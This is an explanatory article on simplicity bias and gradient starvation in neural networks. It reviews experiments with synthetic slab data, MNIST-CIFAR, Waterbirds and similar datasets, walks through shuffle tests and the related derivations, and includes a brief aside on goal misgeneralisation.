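# Why neural networks rely on the simplest predictive feature: simplicity bias and gradient starvation

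## What do "simple feature" and "relying on a feature" mean?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions of their input. When several properties of the training data predict the right answer, a network often relies on the easiest one and makes little use of the rest, even when a harder property is more reliable. Gradient starvation is one proposed cause. In this account, once the network fits the examples using the easy property, the gradient becomes so small that the network learns little about the other properties.

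*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A learner that has to name the best move can either learn chess or learn to read the arrows. Both methods get every position in the book right, but only chess helps with a book that has no arrows. Pezeshki and colleagues expect a network with no outside knowledge to learn to read the arrows, because that is simpler. They think the harm comes from failing to learn chess, not from the arrows themselves. They adapted the example from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020), which describes two second-hand puzzle books, one with arrows and one with handwritten solutions. A learner could master both books by using a different trick for each.

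### Training a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. A feature is any property of the input that can help predict the label, such as the colour or shape of a digit. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a neural network classifier computes a single number f(x), called the logit, for each input x. The sign of the logit gives the predicted class, and 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) gives the predicted probability of class +1.

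Classifiers are usually trained to minimize a measure of error called cross-entropy loss, which for one example equals log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). A logit of 0, which means indecision, gives a loss of 0.69. A logit of 5 gives a loss of 0.007 if it is on the correct side and 5.007 if it is on the wrong side. The loss keeps shrinking as the logit grows in the correct direction, but it never reaches zero.

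Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight in the network changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step. Standard training minimises the average loss over the training set, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This average counts every example equally and does not depend on which feature the network used to lower the loss.

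The margin of an example is its distance on the correct side of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The word has caused some confusion because people can measure that distance in the output (as y·f(x)), in the space of the network's internal features, or in the input, as the smallest change to the pixels that would flip the prediction. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have the largest possible margin in its internal features but a small one in the input.

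A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not under the test conditions, while a core feature predicts it in both. For a reader who moves on to unmarked books, the arrows are spurious and the chess is core, but the arrows remain good evidence for a reader who only opens books by the same publisher. Because the distinction depends on the test conditions, a network cannot learn it from a training set in which the two features always agree.

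When a spurious feature sometimes disagrees with the label, researchers sort the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The groups where the two agree are called majority groups, and the rest are minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) reports it alongside average accuracy, because a small minority group barely affects the average.

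### Predictive, complicated, prominent

Papers often describe one feature as "easier" than another without saying in what respect. A feature's predictiveness is how often it gives the right label when used as well as possible. Its complexity depends on how complex a function a model needs to use it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with white swans and bears. A nearly linear rule based only on colour classifies most of the animals correctly but gets polar bears wrong. A rule based on shape could be almost perfect, but it has to be far more complex.

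Prominence is a property of the input, such as the feature's size, its contrast, or the number of examples that contain it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied prominence in images that each show a circle and a square, where the colour of each object carries one feature. Enlarging the circle doesn't change how predictive its colour is or the kind of rule needed to read it, yet the network they trained tended to favour the larger object even when it was the less predictive one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, studied the effect of frequency in a network with one hidden layer, using very restricted data that amounts to one repeated input per class. The time to reach a given confidence on a class is inversely proportional to both the class's share of the examples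 and the size (the norm) of its input. With inputs of equal size, a class with three quarters of the data reaches that confidence about three times as fast as the other.

Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to cover both complexity and prominence, but they manipulate the two separately. They scale a feature up to make it more prominent, or pass it through layers of a random nonlinear network to make it harder to recover. Most of their experiments use only scaling, so their main findings are about prominence. They also object that the "strength" of a feature in the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues mixes predictiveness with availability. The objection seems right, and it means that a theorem about strong and weak features does not by itself show whether the strong feature wins because it is more predictive or because it is more available.

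For complexity, the most concrete definition comes from Shah and colleagues. The simplicity of a feature is the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. Fewer pieces means simpler. They build synthetic data from single coordinates that make the count easy:

- In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. One cut separates them.
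- In a 3-slab coordinate, one class occupies the middle and the other lies on both sides, so a boundary needs two cuts.
- In general a k-slab coordinate has k alternating regions and needs k − 1 pieces, which makes four for a 5-slab and six for a 7-slab.

Because the definition refers to the best accuracy the feature allows, a feature can be simple without being perfectly predictive. Shah and colleagues make a noisy version of the linear coordinate by spreading 10% of the points evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, where the two classes overlap. A single cut then gets 95% accuracy, and no other rule on that coordinate does better. The noisy feature is therefore as simple as the original but less predictive than a 7-slab, which allows 100%.

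The number of pieces in a boundary can be counted exactly for these coordinates, but it is only an analogy for photographs, since researchers don't count the pieces in a boundary between cars and trucks. They treat handwritten zeros and ones as simple because a linear classifier can separate them, and vehicles as complex because telling them apart takes a more powerful model.

Simplicity can also mean that a model takes few bits to describe, the definition that *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) surveys other readings, including one that equates simplicity with small weights. These definitions can rank features differently. For example, a regular pattern of a thousand stripes needs about a thousand straight pieces, but a one-line formula describes it.

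### Shuffling a feature

A model relies on a feature if its outputs depend on that feature. High accuracy does not show which features a model relies on. Suppose a training set has four images, all either red crosses labeled +1 or green rings labeled −1. A model that outputs +1 for red and −1 for green classifies all four correctly without relying on shape.

| Image | Colour | Shape | Label | Model's output | Colour after a shuffle | Output after the shuffle |
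|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | cross | +1 | +1 | red | +1 |
| 2 | red | cross | +1 | +1 | green | −1 |
| 3 | green | ring | −1 | −1 | red | +1 |
| 4 | green | ring | −1 | −1 | green | −1 |

The model scores 100% while ignoring a feature that predicts the label perfectly. A model that used only shape would score 100% as well, and so would one that used both. To tell them apart, take the colours, deal them out again at random among the images, and leave everything else in place. Colour no longer carries the label, and in the shuffle above accuracy drops to two out of four. Dealing out the shapes again would change none of the outputs. (With four images a shuffle restores the original colours one time in six; with thousands of images the accuracy settles close to 50%.)

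Shah and colleagues formally test whether a model relies on a set of features by replacing those features with values drawn independently from the same data. This keeps each value ordinary but removes its link to the label. They then examine the model's accuracy, its logits, and how well the logits rank positive examples above negative ones.

The last check can reveal reliance on a feature even when shuffling that feature doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose a model's logit is twice the colour plus the shape, where red and cross count as +1 and green and ring as −1. On the training images the logits are 3 and −3. Shuffling the shapes shrinks some of them to 1 or −1, but every sign stays correct, so accuracy remains 100% and the ranking remains perfect. Judging by accuracy alone, we would wrongly conclude that the model uses only colour. For this reason, Shah and colleagues say a model relies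 exclusively on a feature only if shuffling that feature brings accuracy down to chance and scrambles the logits across the two classes, while shuffling everything else leaves the logits essentially unchanged. Several of their networks met that standard.

Deleting a feature is a cruder test than shuffling it, because the deleted feature can still influence the output. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) blacked out the half of an image that contained a handwritten 0 or 1. They warn that a network may treat the empty half as evidence of a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

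If two features are both imperfect, the best possible classifier may give weight to each, so some reliance on the less reliable one can also be correct. To measure bias, Hermann and colleagues feed the trained model 900 combinations of the two feature values, score how closely its decisions follow one feature rather than the other, and subtract the score of the statistically optimal classifier. They count only the difference as bias.

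All of these tests measure the network's outputs. If a network represents a feature in its internal layers but gives it almost no weight in the final score, shuffling the feature will not reveal that the network represents it.

### Four standard datasets

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, in which a network must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and each digit is coloured red or green so that colour agrees with the label on 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. This is weaker evidence for simplicity bias than it seems, because colour is the more predictive feature in training as well as the simpler one. The flipped labels limit shape to 75% accuracy,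 while colour is right about 85% of the time across the two training sets, so the rule based on shape and colour that maximizes training accuracy would follow colour on every image.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. An image network trained in the standard way had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, weighted to match the training mix, and an accuracy of 60.0% on the group where it did worst.

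CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues use it for a task in which the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. About 2% of the men and only about a quarter of the women are blond, so being male is strong evidence of dark hair, while being female is weak evidence of either hair color.

Each image in MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset from Shah and colleagues, stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photo. A 0 always sits above a car and a 1 always above a truck, so both halves predict the label equally well, but the digit is much simpler. This removes the confound in Colored MNIST, where the simpler cue is also more predictive. Kirichenko and colleagues use a wider family of datasets called Dominoes, in which the lower half may instead show other digits or clothing, and the upper digit agrees with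 the label on 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

### What training success leaves open

The same ambiguity arises over goals in alignment research. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, a high reward does not show which one the system has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma that any training environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce it.

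More testing of the same kind does not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides game levels into those that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy and those that do not. The trained agents did well on the non-distinguishing levels. On the distinguishing levels, they often scored poorly on the intended goal but kept enough skill to score on the proxy, which had played no part in training. They would have passed an evaluation made up only of non-distinguishing levels.

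Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, created this ambiguity deliberately. They trained agents to reach a goal object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The reward did not favour redness over the cross shape. They then tested 108 such agents, most of them trained on two goals in turn, in mazes that each held two objects, covering 276 pairs. A single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Among agents trained on a single goal, shape tended to affect this choice more than colour did, the opposite of what Colored MNIST alone would probably suggest.

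## Do networks really ignore every feature but the simplest?

In some experiments, networks do ignore every feature but the simplest, as far as shuffling the features can detect. The best-known evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who in 2020 trained networks on data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly and one is simpler than the rest. Other controlled studies, mostly from the next three years, also found that networks favour easier features, but that they often relied on them only partly. In an October 2026 study, networks that could use either of two features always used the more reliable one, provided they had enough examples.

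### One simple cue and 49 complex features

Each example in Shah and colleagues' two main datasets is a list of 50 numbers. LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and MS-(5,7) has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates. Any single coordinate determines the label. A random rotation before training spreads every feature across all 50 inputs, so a network can't find a feature by reading just one input.

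They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs (a kind of recurrent network) on these lists, with one or two layers. On the 50,000 training images of MNIST-CIFAR, they trained four standard image networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Then they shuffled either the simple cue or everything else and scored how well the logits still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

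| Data | Simple cue | Other features | Score with the simple cue shuffled | Score with everything else shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | one linear coordinate | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | one 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | vehicle photo | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

Networks ignored 5-slab coordinates when a linear coordinate was available, but relied solely on a 5-slab coordinate when the alternatives were 7-slabs. So whether networks use a feature depends on how simple it is compared with the others available. The networks could also learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue and kept the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the slabs. A GoogLeNet trained only on the vehicle photos told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, but the same architecture ignored the photo when a digit appeared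 above it.

They then varied almost everything else about the set-up. A network with 2,000 hidden units still scored 0.5 and 1.0 when the data had 249 complex features and only one simple one. The result also held for data with one linear coordinate and a single 7-slab, and for other pairs of digits and photo classes. It held with Adam and RMSProp in place of stochastic gradient descent, with four different activation functions, with dropout, and with starting weights ten times smaller or larger than usual.

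The starting weights did matter when they already encoded the complex features. Shah and colleagues first trained a network to classify by slabs alone. They then mixed its weights with random ones in varying proportions, replaced a slab that the network wasn't using with a linear coordinate, and trained it again. When the mixture was at least half random, the network ended up relying on the linear coordinate alone. With no random weights, it kept some reliance on the slabs but also started using the linear coordinate. They suspect it did so because the training loss was not quite zero when retraining began.

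Two works from 2026 repeated the MNIST-CIFAR test. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 48.05% with randomised digits and stayed at 99.85% with randomised photos. A network trained with the paper's proposed regulariser did no better, at 47.95% and 99.90%. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used a harsher test on a four-layer fully connected network, replacing each digit with one from the opposite class. The error was close to 100%, as expected of a network that looks only at the digit, and swapping the photos had no effect. Yunis got the same kind of network to use the photos by blocking the strongest weight directions of earlier networks, but this didn't carry over to larger image models. These replications make the original finding hard to doubt, but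 they use the same dataset, so they don't show whether it holds on other data.

### A simple cue that is wrong 5% of the time

In all of these experiments the simple cue always predicts the correct label, so a network that uses only this cue loses no accuracy on data like its training data. On MNIST-CIFAR the digit is arguably the better choice, because networks can classify the digits almost without error but not the photos. An experiment can show that simplicity bias can make a network worse at its own task only if the simple cue is less reliable than a complex feature the network could have learned.

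Shah and colleagues built such a case with 40,000 examples, each containing 49 coordinates of the 7-slab type and the noisy linear coordinate, which alone allows at most 95% accuracy. Fully connected networks trained on the same number of examples with only the slab coordinates reached about 100% test accuracy.

Six networks, each with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, reached test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9% with the noisy coordinate included. For each network, Shah and colleagues had tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay and kept the one that did best on validation data. Shuffling the noisy coordinate dropped accuracy to about 49.8%, so the networks were still getting nothing usable from 49 perfectly predictive features.

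Their training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. A network that followed only the linear coordinate would have scored about 95% on the training set too, so these networks must have fitted most of the examples on which that coordinate fails, in a way that did not help on new examples. Shah and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the noise in the linear coordinate. They found that stronger weight decay prevented it but left both training and test accuracy at 95%.

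The linear cue did not fit every example, so some learning signal remained, but the networks used it to memorise the exceptions when they could have learned a slab. This complicates the idea that networks ignore complex features because there is nothing left to learn.

The experiment covers only one synthetic dataset, fully connected networks and stochastic gradient descent, and Shah and colleagues point out that a failed search over settings doesn't prove that no setting would work. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) uses an image counterpart, MNIST-CIFAR, in which the digit agrees with the label on 95% of images and the photo always agrees. The contrast is weaker there because GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy from the photos alone, about the same as the digit gives. Relying on the digit clearly lowers accuracy only on a test set where digit and label are unrelated.

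### What total reliance costs

A network that relies on one feature out of 50 is easier to fool than one that uses them all. If a classifier averaged the evidence from all the features, an attacker would have to alter many of them, and the classifier's margin in the input would grow with the square root of the number of features. A classifier that uses one feature has only that feature's margin.

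Shah and colleagues tested this with universal perturbations, which add the same small change to every input. On LMS-5, 99.6% of the perturbation was along the linear coordinate. On MS-(5,7), 99.9% was along the single 5-slab, and on MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% was on the digit's pixels. These changes wrecked the networks' accuracy. The perturbations for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were nearly identical, which may help explain why an attack designed for one model often works on another.

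Shuffling gives each example all 49 complex features from one other example, which has the opposite label about half the time. In those cases, the 49 features point to one class and the simple cue points to the other. The logits stayed essentially the same, so the network was as confident as when all 50 features agreed. A monitor that flags unusual inputs by checking for low confidence would miss these examples.

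Ensembles, a common remedy, did not help when the networks could all rely on the same simple feature. An ensemble averages the predictions of several independently trained networks, which helps when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues first tested ensembles on data with only 5-slab coordinates and too few examples to learn them well. Individual networks relied on different slabs and scored about 75%, while ensembles of five and ten networks scored about 15 and 20 points higher. The researchers then used data with 7-slab coordinates and a noisy linear coordinate that predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time. Every network followed the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%.

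Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered, made networks more robust but did not make them use the complex features. The test data had ten 5-slabs with small margins and ten more complex 7-slabs with margins three times as large. A classifier that used all 20 features could withstand perturbations of size up to 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand up to 0.30. The larger networks withstood perturbations up to 0.25 using only the 5-slabs. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

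On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to 98–99%, and Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photos. (The supporting scores are about 0.5 under a heading that refers to randomised photos, which would mean the opposite. They are probably the scores for randomised digits.)

### Studies where reliance was partial

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar contest with four visual cues instead of two. The images show simple shapes on a black background, varying in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, any one of the four cues identifies which of three classes an image belongs to. The test images contain every combination of cue values, and the researchers score each network four times, using a different cue to define the right answer each time. A network that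 uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when any other cue does.

All three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues tried scored close to 100% for colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer scored 33.3% for the other cues, so they again relied entirely on colour. A ResNet20, a convolutional network, also picked up size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size took its place.

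One way to estimate a cue's complexity is to find the smallest ResNet20 that can memorise the labels for that cue alone. This took about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks used the cues in this order, from simplest to most complex.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the match by counting solutions. If weights are drawn at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description, so far more weight settings produce a colour rule than an orientation rule. This explanation doesn't involve gradients, so it competes with gradient starvation or at least supplements it. To test it, they took networks that already classified by shape, size or orientation, added random noise to the weights, and retrained them. The more noise they added, the more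 the retrained networks relied on colour. Networks that started out classifying by colour still did so after retraining, even with large amounts of noise. By this measure, however, shape solutions were more common than size solutions, which reverses the order of the complexity estimates.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) also found that colour came first when they trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes. When two features predicted the label equally well, colour was easier to read from the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, which suggests that easy features are those that can already be read from a network with random weights. The ranking isn't universal, since shape tended to matter more than colour for Brown and Young's maze agents.

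Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network will rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. They gave a small fully connected network 32 bits. Sixteen carried an easy feature that a linear rule can read, and the other 16 carried a harder one that depends on whether a count is odd or even, which no linear rule can read. The hard feature was right 90% of the time, and they varied the easy one from 50% to 100%. The network used the hard feature when the easy one was close to chance, and at 80% it already relied more on the easy one. The noisy-cue experiment of Shah and colleagues also showed a network relying on a less reliable easy feature, but here the shift was gradual. The training set had only 256 examples, which may account for part of the preference.

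In 2023, Hermann and colleagues measured how much networks rely on one of two features over the other, using 3,200 training examples and a core feature that was right 90% of the time. When both features were equally reliable, networks leaned towards the one with the larger scale. When the scale difference was large enough, they leaned towards it even if it was less reliable. At a 64-fold difference, they leaned towards a feature that was right 85% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means relying on the larger-scale feature no more than the best classifier does, one example network scored 0.53.

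Linear models showed little bias towards the less reliable feature, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks were more biased. In images of a circle and a square, giving the circle four times the area of the square was enough to bias a ResNet18 towards the less reliable feature.

In the clearest counterexample, *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained fully connected networks and small transformers on features that depend on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. The network has to discover which bits count, so a feature with more bits is harder to learn. One feature always had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time. The other had 6 to 12 bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. With 80,000 training examples or more, both kinds of network learned to use the more reliable feature in every case, even when it was harder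 to learn. With less data they often did not. This fits Marty and colleagues' prediction that networks move from simple to complex features as the training set grows.

The new tests differ in several ways from the noisy-cue experiment, where 40,000 examples did not help. Their easy feature is itself nonlinear, the gap in reliability can be larger, and Paren trained with Adam-type optimisers. Nobody seems to have tested which of these explains the different results.

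Paren, a harder test from the same study, combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more. Both kinds of network could learn a 16-bit perfect feature from the same number of examples when it was the only feature in the data. The weak features therefore seem to have made the perfect feature harder to learn, though the longer input they created may also have contributed.

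The easiest distractors did the least harm, the opposite of what would happen if easier cues always did more to block harder features. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, the networks did well until the perfect feature reached 14 bits. This may be because five 2-bit features leave less input to search through. Drawing fresh examples for every training step consistently improved the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse.

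### From separable features to photographs

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results apply more widely, and there are good reasons for caution. Their features are separable by construction, so a researcher can shuffle one coordinate and leave the other 49 untouched. In a photograph of an animal, the outline, fur, colour and background overlap, and nobody has a full list of the features that predict the label. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly criticises earlier measures of simplicity bias for depending on carefully controlled datasets.

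Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label equally well. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated the way colour had. The three cues together also did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were also using some other feature that the dataset doesn't label.

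Networks also seem to rely only partly on the background in Waterbirds. A network that used only the background would have scored close to 0% on its worst group, but Sagawa and colleagues measured 60%. Hermann and colleagues varied how reliably the background predicts the type of bird, while keeping the bird itself 99% reliable. As the background became more reliable, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for the best possible classifier. Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect for smiling in a CelebA task where the label is attractiveness.

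The comparison with the best possible classifier probably exaggerates the bias. That classifier is given the type of bird in the picture, whereas a network has to identify it from pixels and sometimes gets it wrong. When a network can't identify the bird, giving the background some extra weight is reasonable. The argument also risks being circular, because Hermann and colleagues infer that the background is easier to use from networks' excessive reliance on it.

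They found better evidence by manipulating the images directly. They enlarged the birds, or removed patches or colour from the background, none of which changes how well the background predicts the label. Each change improved accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted. So how easy a feature is to use does affect real image networks, though it is hard to say by how much.

It may not be possible to fully separate ease from reliability on such data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defines its own measure of how available a feature is to a network, and finds that a shortcut's availability rises with its correlation with the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut when a dataset has several. In Waterbirds, for example, the background is one shortcut and the class imbalance is another. About 77% of the training images show landbirds, so a network can do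 fairly well by always guessing "landbird."

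## How can learning one feature stop the learning of another?

In a network trained with cross-entropy loss, an example has less effect on the weights as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. Once a simple cue makes the network confident and correct on an example, that example has little effect on any weight, including those that would pick up a harder feature. This is the basic form of gradient starvation, and it can occur even in a linear model with two inputs. It is less clear whether it explains why large networks ignore features. The best-known theorem covers a narrow case and excludes cues that are sometimes wrong, which cause the most trouble in practice.

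### The learning signal from one example

For an example with output margin m, the slope of the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−m)) with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight is this slope times the derivative of m with respect to that weight. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) therefore scales the example's entire contribution to learning. It is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability (m = 0), 0.007 at m = 5 and 0.993 at m = −5. It depends only on the total margin, regardless of which feature produced it.

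Take a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that starts with both weights at zero, and let every input be (4y, y). A positive example is then (4, 1) and a negative one (−4, −1). Either number gives the label without error and both are equally simple to use, but the first is four times as large, so the two features differ only in prominence. With very small steps, gradient descent raises w₁ at the rate 4/(1 + e^m) and w₂ at the rate 1/(1 + e^m). Since m = 4w₁ + w₂, the margin grows at the rate 17/(1 + e^m), and integrating from zero gives

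m + e^m − 1 = 17t,

where t is training time. Without the larger number, the same steps give m + e^m − 1 = t.

| Training time t | Total margin | Part from the larger feature | Part from the smaller feature | Smaller feature trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.11 | 4.81 | 0.30 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 9.74 | 9.17 | 0.57 | 6.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.65 | 15.67 | 0.98 | 13.82 |

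By t = 10 the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.006. The smaller feature contributes 0.30 to the margin, compared with 2.18 if it had trained alone. On an input with only the smaller feature, the model gives the correct class a probability of 57%, compared with 90% for a model trained on that feature alone. If the larger feature changes sign, so that the input is (−4y, y), the logit for the true label is 0.30 − 4.81, or about −4.5, and the model confidently predicts the wrong label.

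If the factor had stayed at 0.5, w₂ would have grown at the same speed with or without the larger feature, so the whole gap between the last two columns comes from the shrinking factor.

The smaller feature's contribution never stops growing, though. It is always exactly 1/17 of the margin, which grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so longer training is a very slow remedy. After a million units of time the smaller feature contributes 0.98, a level it would have passed before t = 3 on its own. Meanwhile, the logit on a reversed input has worsened to about −14.7.

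### Frequent features and rare ones

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in 2018 to describe how a frequent feature can hinder the learning of a rarer one. In their setup, every example of one class contains a feature x₁, a fraction p of them also contains a feature x₂, and the other class contains neither, so any input with x₂ belongs to the first class. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example of that class. Their theorem limits how confident the network can then be about an input that contains only x₂.

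The logit for x₂ alone is at most p times the logit required by the stopping rule. A confidence of 99.99% corresponds to a logit of 9.2, so if x₂ occurs in a tenth of the examples, its own logit is at most 0.92, which is a probability of 72%. If x₂ occurs in one example in a hundred, the probability is at most 52%, barely better than chance.

The proof compares two growth rates. The contribution of x₂ grows only on examples that contain both features, where x₁ has already reduced the error. The contribution of x₁ grows on those examples and on all the others, so it always gains at least 1/p times as fast. (The main version of the proof also assumes that x₁ starts ahead by the same ratio.)

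Rarity alone would hold x₂ back much less. In a linear model with features of equal size, suppose x₂ occurs in a tenth of the examples but never alongside x₁. Its logit then lags by a little over 2, so the predicted probability from x₂ is about 99.9% when that from x₁ is 99.99%. The earlier 72% for x₂ is so low because x₂ shares its examples with a feature that already fits them.

Because the theorem applies at a stopping time, it describes slow learning, like the linear example. The learning is so slow that, for x₂ alone to reach 99% when it occurs in a tenth of the examples, the network's confidence on the ordinary examples would have to come within about 10^−20 of certainty.

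Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested this effect on photographs. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a public dataset, then trained a standard deep network on the modified pictures. The network correctly classified all of the modified test pictures but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that brightness, the most frequent feature, starved all the others.

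The result fits that conclusion, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Brightness is also simple to use and changes every pixel, so the network would probably have relied on it for its simplicity or prominence anyway. And a low score on untouched pictures doesn't distinguish between a network that learned nothing about ears and whiskers and one that learned something about them but gave more weight to brightness.

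### Features as directions in a linearised network

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues replace frequency with a more general notion of strength. They train a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in a plane. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. They then shift the points slightly, so that a straight line fits between the classes with a gap of 0.1. The network now learns an almost straight boundary that runs very close to the points, and it barely uses their vertical position.

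So a small change that made the problem easier also made the learned solution more fragile. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did dropout, batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

To explain this, they analyse a linearised network, whose margins are a linear function of its weights. The whole training problem then fits into one matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each weight. Each entry records how much a small change in that weight changes that example's margin. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Pezeshki and colleagues call each direction a feature:

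- The strength of feature j, written s_j, is the singular value of its direction, which measures how strongly the margins react when the weights move that way.
- The number u_ij is the amount of feature j in example i. It is positive if moving along the direction pushes the example towards its correct label, and negative if it pushes the example away.
- The response z_j is how much the trained network uses feature j. It is the sum of all the examples' margins, each multiplied by u_ij.

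These features differ from the ones a person would name, such as colour and shape. Because colour and shape occur together in the same images, the decomposition can blend them into one direction. In the (4y, y) data, multiplying each input by its label always gives (4, 1), so the matrix has a single direction and the decomposition yields one feature where a person would count two. By the formal definition, no feature starves another in this example, even though the mechanism is clearly at work.

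Feature i starves feature j if raising the strength of feature i lowers z_j*, the response to feature j at the training optimum, where the gradient is zero.

The loss in their analysis is the sum of log(1 + e^(−m_i)) over the examples, plus λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, where λ sets the amount of weight decay. They track one variable per example, α_i, which lies between 0 and 1. At the optimum α_i equals 1/(1 + e^(m_i)), the same factor as before, so it measures how much learning signal the example still supplies. The variables change according to

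dα_i/dt = η [ log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − (1/λ) Σ_k K_ik α_k ],

where η is the learning rate and K_ik = Σ_j u_ij s_j² u_kj measures how much examples i and k have in common. The logarithm is the margin that corresponds to α_i. The sum over k is the margin that the weights produce if each example has contributed to them in proportion to its own α. The variables settle when these two margins agree for every example. Where two examples share a strong feature, K_ik is large, and a large α on one of them pushes the α of the other down.

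Once the variables have settled, the response to each feature is

z_j* = (s_j²/λ) Σ_i u_ij α_i*.

In this formula, the network's final use of a feature depends on the feature's own strength and on how much signal remains in the examples that contain it. If the network has already fitted those examples using another feature, their α values are small, so z_j* is small as well.

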